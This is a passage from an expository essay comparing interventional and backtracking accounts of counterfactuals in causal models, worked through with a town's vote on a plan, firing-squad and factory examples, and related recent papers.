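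| Compliance, *C* = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The vote and compliance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Support, *S* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If we set only the vote, the town chooses a plan that its people won't help to carry out. If we set only compliance, nothing changes, because there is no plan to comply with. If we set both, people who dislike the plan vote for it and then do everything it requires, and welfare is 10 even though public opinion and everything before the vote are unchanged. Someone can therefore answer 10 without changing the history, if she takes "adopted" to include compliance as well as the vote.

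(An announcement would be another variable, coming after the vote. If officials declared that the plan had passed and then carried it out, welfare would be −4 again, but the voters would still have rejected it, and hardly anyone would say that *people* had adopted the plan.)

In Pearl's description of a medical trial, the researchers assign treatments and also convince the subjects to obey. If the organisers of a pilot scheme persuade every participant to cooperate, they measure the effect of adoption with compliance. Their result of 10 can't be used to predict what will happen in a town whose council adopts the plan and lets people behave as they like. Compliance also consists of many choices, one for each person. Someone deciding whether to do her part can set only her own choice, which may make almost no difference if no one else complies.

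If support is set instead, the equation for *A* stays in place and produces adoption, with welfare at 10. This is still an intervention, since Pearl's definition allows background variables as antecedents, and it answers the question "What if the public had supported the plan?" Someone who is asked about adoption and infers that there must have been support is backtracking. She also arrives at 10, but only she has to explain why she chose support over an emergency, which would also have produced adoption but left welfare at −24.

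A town can be disposed to adopt plans without supporting them. Some towns, for example, approve whatever their leader proposes. That habit would have the same effect as the decree, producing adoption and nothing else, and welfare would be −4. Anyone who supposes a different kind of town therefore has to say what kind.

### When the other equations hold

Deleting one equation is useful only if the rest remain true afterwards. Early economists called this property *autonomy*. Pearl illustrates it with a circuit diagram, where an engineer can replace one logic gate and still predict the output because the other gates work as before. According to the summary of *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a chapter of *Causality*, the main purpose of causal models is to evaluate actions and policies that nobody had in mind when building the model. A model can do that only if its equations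 are autonomous.

Pearl applies the idea to taxes. In the period covered by economists' data, governments raised and lowered taxes in response to economic conditions and political pressure. An official who wants to compare two tax rates under the same conditions has to remove that dependence from the model. She can't set the nation's taxes at random, so she has to use data generated under the original model to work out how the altered model would behave.

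Decrees fall on towns at random and affect welfare only through adoption, so if many towns follow these equations, the average welfare of those with a decree is −1.8, exactly what do(*A* = 1) gives before the vote. In a trial, a coin toss assigns adoption at random, as the decree does here. A researcher with no record of the decrees could also get −1.8 by grouping the adopting towns by support and emergencies, then weighting each group's average welfare by how common those circumstances are among all towns. This second method works only because some decrees occur. Without them, no town that lacked both support and an emergency would adopt the plan, so the researcher would have no adopters to study in the most common group.

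All of this assumes that the equation for welfare does not depend on why the town adopted the plan. That is a safe assumption for a circuit, since an adder's output depends only on the values of its inputs. But people often care why a decision was made, and the public may react to a surprising one in ways that the equation leaves out. The figure of −4 therefore relies on the unproved claim that an unpopular plan does the same harm whether it results from a decree, a miscount or an unexplained change of heart.

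To be well defined, an intervention on a human choice must set a definite variable to a definite value. "The town adopted this plan or something like it" doesn't do this, because different plans might have different effects. It must also be possible to change the variable without changing the things that make it up. A vote total can't rise from 3,000 to 5,001 while every ballot stays the same, unless "total" means the number that the official reads out. The asker must also say what brings the choice about, unless the effect of the choice is implementation neutral in LeRoy's sense.

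The change also has to come from something outside the model. Pearl accepts that if a model included the entire universe, interventions would disappear, and causation with them, because nothing would separate the person intervening from the thing she was acting on. Scientists avoid this by treating one part of the world as the system and the rest as background. So the more a model explains of the reasons behind a town's votes, the harder it is to say what could have changed the votes without changing the reasons.

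### Surgery instead of miracles

Pearl objects that Lewis's account rests on an abstract idea of similarity between whole worlds. He thinks counterfactuals rest on the mechanisms that govern a world, and that "principled mini-surgeries" should replace Lewis's "elusive 'miracles'". He also argues that ideas of similarity may differ from person to person, so they can't explain why people agree so readily about counterfactuals. Finally, he argues that there are far more possible worlds than a brain could search for the closest one, whereas a few equations are easy to store.

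The argument about storage concerns how people work out counterfactuals in their heads, but Lewis was writing about what makes them true. The argument about agreement is weaker, because Lewis replaced each person's sense of similarity with his list of priorities, and because people don't always agree, as the case of Jim and Jack shows. Pearl wrote in 2013 that the evidence for his theory as an account of how people think was mixed.

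Von Kügelgen and colleagues group Lewis's and Pearl's accounts together on the dilemma about determinism, because both keep the background conditions and break a law, or an equation, at the point of change. The two accounts also agree that if Nixon had pressed the button, the missiles would have launched. For Pearl, this is because setting the button to "pressed" leaves the equation for the missiles in place. Nixon can press the button without the wire being broken, so Pearl never has to compare one miracle with two.

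Pearl also shows that his procedure fits Lewis's method of *imaging*. To suppose that something is true, imaging moves the probability of each world where it is false to the most similar worlds where it is true. The results match Pearl's if imaging treats worlds with the same history as equally similar and divides the probability among them in proportion to what they had before. In the town before the vote, the 0.5985 probability of rejection moves to a world with no support, no emergency and no decree, but with the plan adopted and welfare at −4. The other seven rows don't change, and the average is again −1.8.

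Lewis's and Pearl's accounts differ on the run-up to a choice. Lewis needs a transition period, and in the referendum he has to decide whether 2,001 small miracles make a big one. Pearl can treat the result as a single variable, or give each voter an equation and replace 2,001 of those equations. Either way, public opinion stays at 0 and welfare is −4. But a model includes a run-up only if the modeller writes one in. The modeller has already decided, by choosing the variables, whether there was time for a campaign and whether a campaign would have changed people's minds.

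Elga's egg isn't a problem for Pearl either, because his equations run only from causes to effects and nobody solves them backwards from 8:05. The modeller has to specify that direction, which Lewis had hoped to explain.

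## Backtracking: keeping the causal laws and changing what led to the choice

The backtracking reading keeps every equation and supposes that earlier conditions were different, so it needs neither Lewis's miracles nor Pearl's surgery. Von Kügelgen and colleagues turned this reading into a procedure for causal models, the first general one as far as they know.

Pearl's textbook example of a firing squad illustrates the difference between the two readings. If the court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. If the court gives no order, none of this happens. Suppose the court gave the order and the prisoner is dead. What would have happened if rifleman A had not shot?

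On the intervention reading, the court still gave its order, but A didn't shoot, perhaps because he disobeyed or his rifle jammed. We replace the equation for A's shot and leave the others in place, so the captain signals, B shoots, and the prisoner still dies. On the backtracking reading, A still shoots whenever the captain signals. If he didn't shoot, the captain didn't signal, which means the court gave no order. So B didn't shoot either, and the prisoner is alive.

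Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the readings suit different tasks, and that the question leaves out the background knowledge we would need to choose between them. They don't say that either answer is correct. Their example makes backtracking look easier than it usually is, because the court's order is the only background variable and has only two values. Supposing that A didn't shoot therefore leaves one possible history, whereas the town can come to adopt its plan in seven ways.

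### Several routes to the same change

A second example from the same paper shows what happens when there are several possible histories. It has three variables, each with its own background term:

- *X* = *U*<sub>X</sub>
- *Y* = *X* + *U*<sub>Y</sub>
- *Z* = *X* + *Y* + *U*<sub>Z</sub>

The background terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose in fact *X* is 1, *Y* is 2 and *Z* is 2. The equations imply that *U*<sub>X</sub> is 1, *U*<sub>Y</sub> is 1 and *U*<sub>Z</sub> is −1. What would *Z* have been if *Y* had been 3?

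Pearl's method replaces the equation for *Y* with *Y* = 3. *X* is still 1, so *Z* = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

If we keep the equation for *Y*, then *X* and *U*<sub>Y</sub> have to add up to 3, whereas in fact they add up to 2. The extra 1 can come from either of them, or partly from each:

| What changes | *U*<sub>X</sub> | *U*<sub>Y</sub> | *X* | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only *U*<sub>Y</sub> | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
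| Only *U*<sub>X</sub> | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Both, equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If only *Y*'s own background term changes, the answer is the same as under the intervention. But *X*, like family income in LeRoy's example, affects *Z* directly as well as through *Y*, so the more of the change in *Y* comes from *X*, the higher *Z* is.

### The backtracking conditional

To weigh these histories against one another, von Kügelgen and colleagues add one thing to the causal model. A *backtracking conditional*, written *P*<sub>B</sub>(*u*\* | *u*), is a probability distribution over alternative sets of background values *u*\*, given the actual set *u*. It represents how plausible each alternative is before we take the antecedent into account. The calculation then has three steps:

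1. *Cross-world abduction.* Consider every pair consisting of a possible actual background and an alternative one, with probability *P*(*u*) × *P*<sub>B</sub>(*u*\* | *u*). Discard the pairs whose actual background doesn't fit the facts, and the pairs whose alternative background doesn't make the antecedent true. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
2. *Marginalisation.* For each alternative background, add up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. This gives a distribution over alternative backgrounds alone.
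3. *Prediction.* Apply the unchanged equations to each alternative background, and weight the results by these probabilities.

In backtracking, unlike in Pearl's procedure, we treat the antecedent as evidence about the alternative history. We reason from it back to its causes, as if someone had observed that *Y* was 3 in that history.

For the example with *X*, *Y* and *Z*, the paper uses a normal distribution centred on the actual background values, with variances σ<sub>X</sub>², σ<sub>Y</sub>² and σ<sub>Z</sub>². The larger the variance, the more easily that background term changes. Let *x* be the alternative value of *U*<sub>X</sub>. *U*<sub>Y</sub> must then be 3 − *x*, so *U*<sub>X</sub> has moved by *x* − 1 and *U*<sub>Y</sub> by 2 − *x*. The plausibility of *x* is proportional to

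exp(−(*x* − 1)²/2σ<sub>X</sub>² − (2 − *x*)²/2σ<sub>Y</sub>²).

This is a normal distribution with mean 1 + *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* = σ<sub>X</sub>²/σ<sub>Y</sub>². Since *Z* is *x* + 3 + *U*<sub>Z</sub>, and *U*<sub>Z</sub> averages −1, the mean of *Z* is 3 + *r*/(1 + *r*).

If the two terms change equally easily, *r* is 1 and the mean is 3.5. The mean is 3.2 if *U*<sub>X</sub> has a quarter of the variance of *U*<sub>Y</sub>, and 3.8 if it has four times the variance of *U*<sub>Y</sub>. The mean is always between 3 and 4, and it approaches 3, the value under intervention, as *U*<sub>X</sub> becomes harder to change.

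This is also different from learning that *Y* is 3 in a new case about which we know nothing else, where the expected value of *Z* is 4.5. With *r* at 1, *X* is 1.5 on average in both calculations, but the backtracking answer is lower by 1 because it uses what we know about the actual case, where *U*<sub>Z</sub> is −1.

### The town again

Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, proposed a model of how people think about counterfactuals, and it contains a simple rule that we can apply to the town. Each background variable keeps its actual value with probability *s*, its *stability*. Otherwise we draw a new value using the variable's ordinary chances, and the new value may turn out to be the same as the old one. For a single variable, the backtracking conditional is

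*P*<sub>B</sub>(*u*\* | *u*) = *s* × [1 if *u*\* = *u*, otherwise 0] + (1 − *s*) × *P*(*u*\*).

In the town that rejected the plan, support, emergency and decree were all 0. With *s* at 0.8, the chance that support would be 1 in the alternative history is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The chance is 0.02 for an emergency and 0.01 for a decree. The alternative town adopts the plan unless all three stay at 0, so its chance of adopting is 1 − 0.94 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.088. The first step discards the alternatives in which the town doesn't adopt the plan.

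The rejection completely reveals the actual background, so the second step requires no summing. Any town with public support adopts the plan, so the probability of support given adoption is 0.06/0.088, or about 0.68. The probability of an emergency is about 0.23, and the probability of a decree is about 0.11. These probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 because a town can have more than one reason to adopt. Expected welfare is then −20 × 0.227 + 14 × 0.682 − 4, or about 1.0.

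So if the town had adopted the plan, its welfare would have been about 1 on the backtracking reading, but −4 if we set the decision directly. Its actual welfare was 0, so rejecting the plan was a mistake on the backtracking reading but not on the intervention reading.

Someone who says that the town would never have adopted the plan without public support gets an even higher figure, 10, because she considers only one reason for adopting it. The calculation above averages over all the reasons. Among the alternative histories with adoption, about 66% have only support, with a welfare of 10; about 21% have only an emergency, with a welfare of −24; and about 10% have only a decree, with a welfare of −4. No alternative town has the average welfare of 1. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) explains that some methods report only the most plausible alternative. For the town, that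 would be the history in which only support changes, so the answer would again be 10 and would not reflect the chance of an emergency.

Expected welfare doesn't depend much on *s*:

| Stability *s* | Chance of support | Chance of emergency | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Close to 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.9 |

When *s* is 0, what actually happened makes no difference, and the forecast is the same 1.5 as before for a town that is going to adopt the plan. As *s* rises, a town is less likely to have two reasons at once, and most of the remaining histories contain exactly one change.

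For the town to adopt the plan, something in the background must have changed, and two times in three that something is public support. This is true however close *s* is to 1, so the answer doesn't approach −4 even as the past becomes almost certain to stay the same. If *s* is exactly 1, no alternative town adopts the plan and the calculation has no answer.

### What the data leave open

The backtracking answer is less secure than the narrow range from 0.9 to 1.5 suggests. Because we gave all three variables the same stability, support is three times as likely as an emergency to appear in the alternative history, whatever *s* is. But public opinion might change slowly while emergencies arise suddenly. Suppose support has a stability of 0.95, and emergencies and decrees each have a stability of 0.5. Given adoption, the chance of support is then only 0.17, the chance of an emergency is 0.57,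 and expected welfare is about −13.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also find the stability rule restrictive, because each variable either copies its actual value or ignores it. They leave the choice of conditional open but list three properties it might have. *Preference for closeness* means that the most plausible alternative background is always the actual one. *Symmetry* means that a change from one background to another is as plausible as the change back. *Decomposability* means that the alternative value of each variable depends only on that variable's own actual value.

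At a stability of 0.8, the town's conditional is decomposable and has a preference for closeness, but it isn't symmetric. Support appears with probability 0.06 where it was absent and disappears with probability 0.14 where it was present. Yet under the stability rule, 30% of alternative towns have public support, the same as in reality. The town is therefore a counterexample to the paper's claim that a conditional is symmetric if and only if alternative backgrounds have the same overall distribution as actual ones.

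Symmetry is a questionable goal here because it makes rare conditions too common. If 10% of actual towns had emergencies, and emergencies appeared and disappeared with the same probability of 0.1, then 18% of alternative towns would have them.

The paper's standard conditional makes an alternative background less plausible the further it is from the actual one. For the town, we can measure distance by the number of the three variables that change. This conditional has all three properties. If changes are very implausible, nearly all the weight falls on the histories with a single change, and support, emergency and decree get a third each. Expected welfare is then (10 − 24 − 4)/3 = −6, which is worse than the result under intervention. A conditional can also combine distance with how common each background is. If it multiplies each background's ordinary probability by a very strong penalty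 for distance, expected welfare is about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues replace the conditional with a search for the distribution over alternative backgrounds that makes the antecedent true and lies as close as possible to the distribution that fits the facts, measuring closeness by average squared distance. For the town, this means finding the nearest background that leads to adoption, but three are equally near: support alone, an emergency alone and a decree alone. Every mixture of the three is also equally near, so the answer could be anything from −24 to 10. To break the tie, someone would have to decide whether a change in opinion is a bigger change than an emergency. Liu and colleagues describe minimal change as a modelling choice, one that doesn't follow from keeping the equations.

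*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) points out that we can learn from observation how common each background is, but generally not which alternative to pair with which actual background. We see each town once, with the support it had, and never see what it would have been like otherwise. One could estimate how often opinion changes from one year to the next and use that as a guide to its stability. But someone would still have to decide that a year was the right interval, and far more would change over ten years. This is another form of the question of how long a run-up to allow before a decision.

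The conditional may also change things unrelated to the antecedent. In the example with *X*, *Y* and *Z*, *U*<sub>Z</sub> has no effect on *Y*, but it still varies in the alternative history and adds its variance σ<sub>Z</sub>² to the answer. Similarly, if floods lowered the town's welfare without affecting its vote, a town that had no flood might have one in the alternative history. De Aguas and Jullum see this as a reason to limit which background variables may differ.

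### Antecedents with no solution

An intervention can always make its antecedent true, because it overrides whatever would have prevented it. Backtracking keeps the equations, so it can't make an antecedent true if they rule it out. If *Y* always copies *X*, for instance, no background conditions can make them differ. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call antecedents that conflict with the causal laws "counterlegals", a term they take from the philosopher Tyrus Fisher.

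Some questions that people ask about plans have no backtracking answer. "What if the town had adopted the plan with no support, no emergency and no decree?" has none because no row of the table fits. "What if people who disliked the plan had done their part anyway?" also has none if people are ready to do their part exactly when they support the plan. Someone who wants to know how an unpopular plan would have gone without a decree has to override an equation.

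According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, Fisher proposes to backtrack whenever the equations allow it and otherwise to intervene on as few variables as possible. This rule always gives an answer, but whether we backtrack or intervene can depend on a detail of the model. Under Fisher's rule, we would backtrack in the town as described. We would intervene if we removed support, emergencies and decrees from the equation for adoption, so that the town always rejected the plan.

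### Looking for a lever

Two causal models can have different equations but the same *solutions*, meaning that each setting of the background variables gives the other variables the same values in both models. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in Proposition 8 that such models give identical answers to every backtracking question, whichever conditional is used, because the three steps use only the solutions, the conditional and the probabilities of the backgrounds.

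The simplest case has two variables, *X* and *Y*, and one background variable, *U*. In one model, *X* copies *U* and *Y* copies *X*. In another, *Y* copies *U* and *X* copies *Y*. In a third, both copy *U* directly. The three variables are always equal in every model, so on the backtracking reading, *Y* would have been different if *X* had been different. But if someone intervenes to change *X*, *Y* changes only in the model where *Y* copies *X*.

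In a factory example from Liu and colleagues, a stop signal has halted two production lines, A and B, and the question is whether line B would have kept running if line A had. On the backtracking reading, it would have, because there would have been no signal. On the intervention reading, it would not, because the signal would still have reached line B and stopped it. If line B in a second factory simply copied line A, the backtracking answer would be the same in both factories, but a manager who restarted line A would get line B running only in the second factory.

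The same can happen with the town's plan. Suppose the town's vote is only a ceremony. A regional agency responds to support, emergencies and decrees exactly as the town does, and it carries out all the work, with the same effects on welfare. In every row of the table, the agency acts when the town adopts the plan and stays idle when it doesn't, so the table and every backtracking answer, including the figure of 1.0, are unchanged. But in this version, setting the town's decision to adoption has no effect, so welfare stays at 0 instead of falling to −4. An adviser deciding whether to press for adoption needs to know whether the plan does anything, and she can't learn that from backtracking answers.

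Backtracking can also make a plan look worse by including harm from the circumstances that led to it. Suppose a town without public support adopted the plan in an emergency and ended up with welfare of −24. The only background that leads to rejection is one with no support, no emergency and no decree. On the backtracking reading, if this town had rejected the plan, there would have been no emergency and welfare would have been 0, an improvement of 24. If we instead set the decision to rejection and leave the emergency in place, welfare is −20, an improvement of only 4. The other 20 points come from removing the emergency, which rejecting the plan would not have prevented.

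Someone who can change the background itself is in a better position, because the table gives the town's welfare for every combination of support, emergency and decree, whether the plan is real or a ceremony. If she wins over the public and nothing else changes, welfare will be 10 either way. Proposition 8 hides how the variables *inside* the model, including adoption, affect one another.

*Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) describes backtracking counterfactuals as better suited than interventional ones to questions about how individuals respond to changed circumstances. That seems right when the asker names only the response and wants to know which circumstances would have produced it. If she can name the circumstance, she can set it directly by Pearl's method and doesn't need a backtracking conditional. For example, the answer to "How would the town have done in an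 emergency?" is −24 by this method.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues present their result as an advantage as well as a limit. Backtracking needs only the solutions, so its answers should be easier to estimate than those that require every equation. They recommend it for diagnosing an outcome, or for understanding or contesting a decision. They accept that interventions are the right tool for people who want to act. If a bank tells an applicant that she would get a loan with an extra $5,000 of income, the advice is reliable only if it accounts for how the extra income would affect her savings and anything else that depends on her income.

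### Putting both readings in one framework

*A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that an intervention can be treated as a special case of backtracking when the model is *invertible*, meaning that the background values can be recovered exactly from the values of all the other variables. The model with *X*, *Y* and *Z* is invertible. Setting *Y* to 3 gives *X* = 1 and *Z* = 3, and changing *U*<sub>Y</sub> to 2 gives the same values.

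The firing squad isn't invertible in the way the proof needs. Only the court's order can vary, and neither of its values makes B shoot while A doesn't, so no alternative background gives the same result as the intervention. Even in an invertible model, the theorem shows only that such a background exists. A sensible backtracking conditional might still give most of its weight to other backgrounds.

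Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest combining the two readings in any model by adding a switch to each equation. When the switch is off, the variable follows its usual equation; otherwise, it takes the value the switch gives it. The switches count as background variables, so overriding an equation is one more way the alternative history can differ from the actual one. Setting the relevant switch and holding all other background values fixed gives Pearl's answer. Leaving every switch off gives an ordinary backtracking answer.

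An intermediate case keeps the stability of the town's background variables at 0.8 but adds a small chance, in the alternative history, that something forces adoption regardless of the town's reasons, such as the miscount that could have reversed the referendum. If this chance is 1%, expected welfare given adoption falls from 1.0 to about 0.5. At 5%, it falls to about −0.7, and it changes sign at about 2.4%. So whether rejecting the plan looks like a mistake can depend on how plausible a miscount is compared with a change of heart. Neither Lewis's account nor Pearl's includes this probability, though people may well have a rough idea of it in mind when they disagree about what would have happened.

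Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, get both readings from Lewis's idea of ranking worlds by closeness. In their example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it if hers hadn't. A single background variable determines who throws. Suppose that the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither of them does. Then the bottle would have stayed whole if Billy hadn't thrown, so his throw counts as a cause of the shattering even though Suzy's rock broke the bottle.

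One can prevent this by adding to the antecedent that the background was the same as in the actual world. Suzy then throws even if Billy doesn't, the bottle breaks, and Billy's throw is no longer a cause. Halpern and Pass consider it a strength that their definition can move smoothly between allowing and forbidding backtracking. The example also gives a reason for caution about blame, because whether Billy's throw counts as a cause depends on a ranking of worlds that they stipulated.

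*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) goes further and separates counterfactuals from interventions altogether. A counterfactual there requires only a joint probability distribution over what happens in two worlds. The worlds may be independent, one may completely determine the other, or their dependence may fall anywhere in between, much as stability can range from 0 to 1. One adds information about what interventions would do only when the question requires it. This fits well with Proposition 8, because if backtracking answers don't depend on the causal structure, one can compute them without specifying it.

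Their running example is a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. From an invented table of probabilities, they calculate that she would have had a 0.2 chance of passing if someone had *observed* her attending the class, which is the backtracking question, and about a 0.24 chance if someone had *forced* her to attend. In the town, adoption looks better on the backtracking reading at any common value of *s*, but for this student attendance looks better on the intervention reading, so we can't assume that backtracking gives the more optimistic answer.

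## Limiting which parts of the past may change

The backtracking figure of 1.0 for the town includes histories with an emergency, which someone asking about the plan may want to exclude. Giving emergencies a high stability makes them less likely, but only a stability of exactly 1 excludes them. De Aguas and Jullum build their account on that setting.

### Naming what may change

The modeller first chooses a *scope*, the set of background variables that may differ from their actual values. Every other background variable keeps its actual value. If *e* stands for the values inside the scope and *f* for those outside it, the backtracking conditional becomes

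*P*<sub>B</sub>(*e*\*, *f*\* | *e*, *f*) = *K*(*e*\* | *e*, *f*) × [1 if *f*\* = *f*, otherwise 0],

where *K* gives the plausibility of each alternative for the variables in the scope. The other steps of the backtracking calculation stay the same. If the scope is empty, history can't change, and if it contains every background variable, the result is unrestricted backtracking.

In the town that rejected the plan, suppose only the decree may change. The town can then adopt the plan only if the leader decrees it, and welfare is −4. If only support may change, welfare is 10, and if only the emergency may change, it is −24. These figures don't depend on how plausible each change is. As long as a decree has some chance, for example, it must have happened in any alternative history where the town adopts the plan.

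With two or more variables in the scope, plausibility matters again. These are the results with the stability of 0.8 used earlier:

| Scope | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Decree | −4 |
| Support | 10 |
| Emergency | −24 |
| Support and decree | 8.1 |
| Support and emergency | 1.6 |
| Emergency and decree | −17.4 |
| All three | 1.0 |

The first row matches the intervention reading. Pearl's method leaves the decree at 0 and overrides the vote, whereas in this row the decree is 1 and the vote follows its usual equation. Welfare is the same in both cases because the decree affects only the vote. The second row matches a different intervention, in which someone first wins public support and then lets the town vote as usual.

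The first match depends on the town having something like a decree. Without one, no alternative history in which the town adopts the plan has a welfare of −4. Liu and colleagues measured how much of an intervention's result could have arisen from the unchanged equations in three invented systems. The share was 100% in one, 88% in another and zero in the third.

A scope can also be too narrow. De Aguas and Jullum call an antecedent *feasible* if changes within the scope can make it true, given the facts. Suppose a second town adopted the plan with both public support and an emergency, and ended up with a welfare of −10. Either the support or the emergency would have led to adoption on its own, so "the town rejected the plan" is not feasible if the scope contains only one of them. With both in the scope, the town can reject the plan, and its welfare is 0.

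Adding variables to a scope never makes a feasible antecedent infeasible, provided that the added variables may also stay as they were. This rule doesn't apply when comparing two scopes if neither contains the other. In the second town, for example, a rejection is possible if the scope is support and emergency, but not if it is support and decree.

It is easy to misread a scope as a list of everything that may differ. It restricts only the background, and the effects of a permitted change still spread through the model. De Aguas and Jullum show this with a standard dataset on income, using a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For people with an unfavourable prediction, they allowed only the background term for education to change. In the alternative histories with a favourable prediction, education was higher about 99.6% of the time, but working hours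 were also longer about 77% of the time, and occupation was different about 63% of the time. (They assumed the causal graph and fitted the equations to the data, so these figures illustrate the method and aren't good evidence about the labour market.)

The same thing happens in the version of the town where people do their part in the plan exactly when they support it. If support is in the scope, compliance changes with support. Leaving compliance out of the scope can't keep it at 0, because it has no background variable of its own.

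### When a different history amounts to a policy

Nobody can change the town's history, so it is useful to know when a scoped answer also describes the result of something people could do. De Aguas and Jullum address this for *modified-value policies*, which set one or more variables inside the model to new values that may depend on chance and on the values the variables would otherwise have had. They prove that a scoped backtracking answer is the same as the result of such a policy if two conditions hold.

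The first condition is that the different history must affect the outcome only through the variables the policy sets. A decree affects welfare only through adoption, so a policy of adopting the plan gives the same −4. Public support fails this condition if the policy sets only the vote, because support also makes the plan work. But in the version of the town with a variable for compliance, support works only through the vote and compliance, so a policy that secures both gives the same 10. An emergency harms the town directly, so to match the −24, a policy would have to inflict the damage of an emergency as well as adopt the plan. That figure therefore has little to do with the plan.

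The second condition concerns hidden differences between cases. In an example adapted from De Aguas and Jullum, no town has adopted a plan, and the towns are of two equally common kinds that nobody can tell apart. One kind is nearly ready to adopt the plan and would benefit from it, while the other is further from adopting it and would gain nothing. In an alternative history where every town is one step readier, only the first kind adopts the plan, so every adopter benefits. But a policy that makes towns adopt it regardless of their kind benefits only half of them. Whether a town adopts the plan in the alternative history indicates whether it would benefit, and the policy removes that connection.

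A real council faces this problem when it looks at places where slightly more enthusiasm would have tipped the vote, since those places may also be where the plan would have worked best. The problem doesn't arise in the original town, because its rejection of the plan reveals the whole background.

Even when both conditions hold, the policy may depend on facts that people learn too late to act on. The figure of −4 relies on knowing that the town rejected the plan, whereas the forecast of −1.8 was made before the vote. De Aguas and Jullum therefore treat a policy that uses evidence from after the outcome as a diagnosis. To count as advice, a policy must use only earlier evidence, and people must be able to change the variables it sets.

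### Backtracking only as far as necessary

Choosing a scope by hand takes judgement. In *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that does it automatically. The rule starts from an intervention and changes earlier events only if the intervention is too far-fetched.

In an example from Hao and colleagues, a high-speed bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. If Tom had stayed on his feet, Jerry would have been unhurt. On the intervention reading, Tom stays upright even though the bus brakes just as hard, which may be physically impossible. On their reading, the bus slows down gradually, so Tom has no reason to fall.

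Their procedure can change the variable in the antecedent and any of its causes. It searches for the smallest total change to their observed values that makes the antecedent true and keeps every value "natural", meaning not too improbable given that variable's own causes. It then sets the changed variables to their new values, as in Pearl's method, and computes the consequences. If changing only the antecedent's variable is natural enough, the result is an ordinary intervention.

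To apply this to the town, suppose that a researcher records support and emergencies but not decrees, so that adoption by decree looks like chance. One of the measures of naturalness that Hao and colleagues offer is *p* × *e*<sup>*H*</sup>, where *p* is the probability of a value given its causes and *H* is the entropy of the variable, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Adoption without support or an emergency has a probability of 0.05 and scores 0.061. An emergency scores 0.138, and public support scores 0.553. An alternative history is only as natural as its least natural value, so the answer depends on the minimum score we require:

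| Minimum naturalness | What changes besides the vote | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.061 | Nothing | −4 |
| 0.061 to 0.138 | Support or an emergency, equally close | 10 or −24 |
| 0.138 to 0.553 | Support | 10 |
| Above 0.553 | No history qualifies | None |

As the researcher raises the threshold, the result therefore changes from the intervention answer to a tie between a very good outcome and a very bad one, and then to the most favourable answer. The result also depends on what the researcher records. If the researcher recorded decrees, a decree would count as an extra change, as support or an emergency does. All three histories would then tie at the lowest thresholds, and −4 would no longer be the only answer.

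Hao and colleagues want natural histories partly because they want to predict counterfactual outcomes with machine-learning systems, which are unreliable in situations unlike any in their training data. They also suggest that an unnatural supposition may be irrelevant to blame, because a court might excuse Tom on the ground that the braking left him no alternative.

Both reasons are weaker for someone asking about a plan. Suppose no town has ever adopted the plan without public support. The data then contain no case of an unpopular plan failing, and the rule changes the question to one about a town that supports the plan, where it succeeds. The missing evidence is a good reason to distrust any figure for an unpopular plan, but a figure for a popular plan still answers a different question. The voters also differ from Tom because they could have voted the other way. Hao and colleagues claim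 only that their account is useful for some purposes, not that it is the only correct one.

### The fewest changes

Other accounts use no thresholds and instead keep changes to a minimum. The philosopher Eric Hiddleston proposed one in 2005 that keeps the causal laws and compares alternative histories by their *breaks*, meaning variables that change although none of their causes did. He prefers one history to another if its breaks are only some of the other's breaks. He also prefers histories that preserve as much as possible of what the antecedent doesn't influence. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in every history that remains after these comparisons.

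In the town, the histories with only support, only an emergency or only a decree each involve one break. None of these breaks is part of another, so all three histories survive. All we can say about welfare is that it would have been different from 0. It isn't true that it would have been 10, or that it would have been −4, or even that the plan would have helped.

But suppose we leave decrees out of the model and say that a town with no support and no emergency adopts the plan by chance 5% of the time. The break can now occur at the vote, leaving support and the absence of an emergency unchanged. That history ranks above the others, so welfare would have been −4. Whether Hiddleston's rule gives a definite answer therefore depends on whether the modeller represents the decree as a separate variable or as part of the randomness of the vote.

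Hiddleston's account does not cover antecedents that the laws rule out. Tyrus Fisher started from that account to fill this gap. His rule is to backtrack if the equations allow it and otherwise to override as few of them as possible. Von Kügelgen and colleagues count Fisher, along with Woodward, among those who think each reading is appropriate in some circumstances.

In the town model with a variable for compliance, Fisher's question becomes: what if people who disliked the plan had adopted it and then done their part anyway? We have to override the equation for compliance, because people normally do their part only if they support the plan. We can keep the equation for adoption if we assume there was a decree or an emergency. On a natural application of the rule, we therefore override only compliance and backtrack to explain the vote, so welfare is 10 with a decree and −10 with an emergency.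 That seems wrong, because the question was only about reluctant people doing as the plan required. Someone willing to override one equation to consider them would probably rather override the vote as well than assume an emergency.

Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, redefines intervention as changing the values of background variables. The change therefore comes from outside the model, at an earlier point than the antecedent, and every equation stays in place. LeRoy had introduced a similar idea of intervention.

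Only *minimal* sets of changes count, meaning sets in which every change is needed to make the antecedent true. This explains why John would be the same height if his shirt were green, since making him taller does nothing to change his shirt. A counterfactual is true if it holds under every minimal set of changes. In the town, there are again three minimal sets, which change only support, only emergency, or only decree, and none of them has a probability attached.

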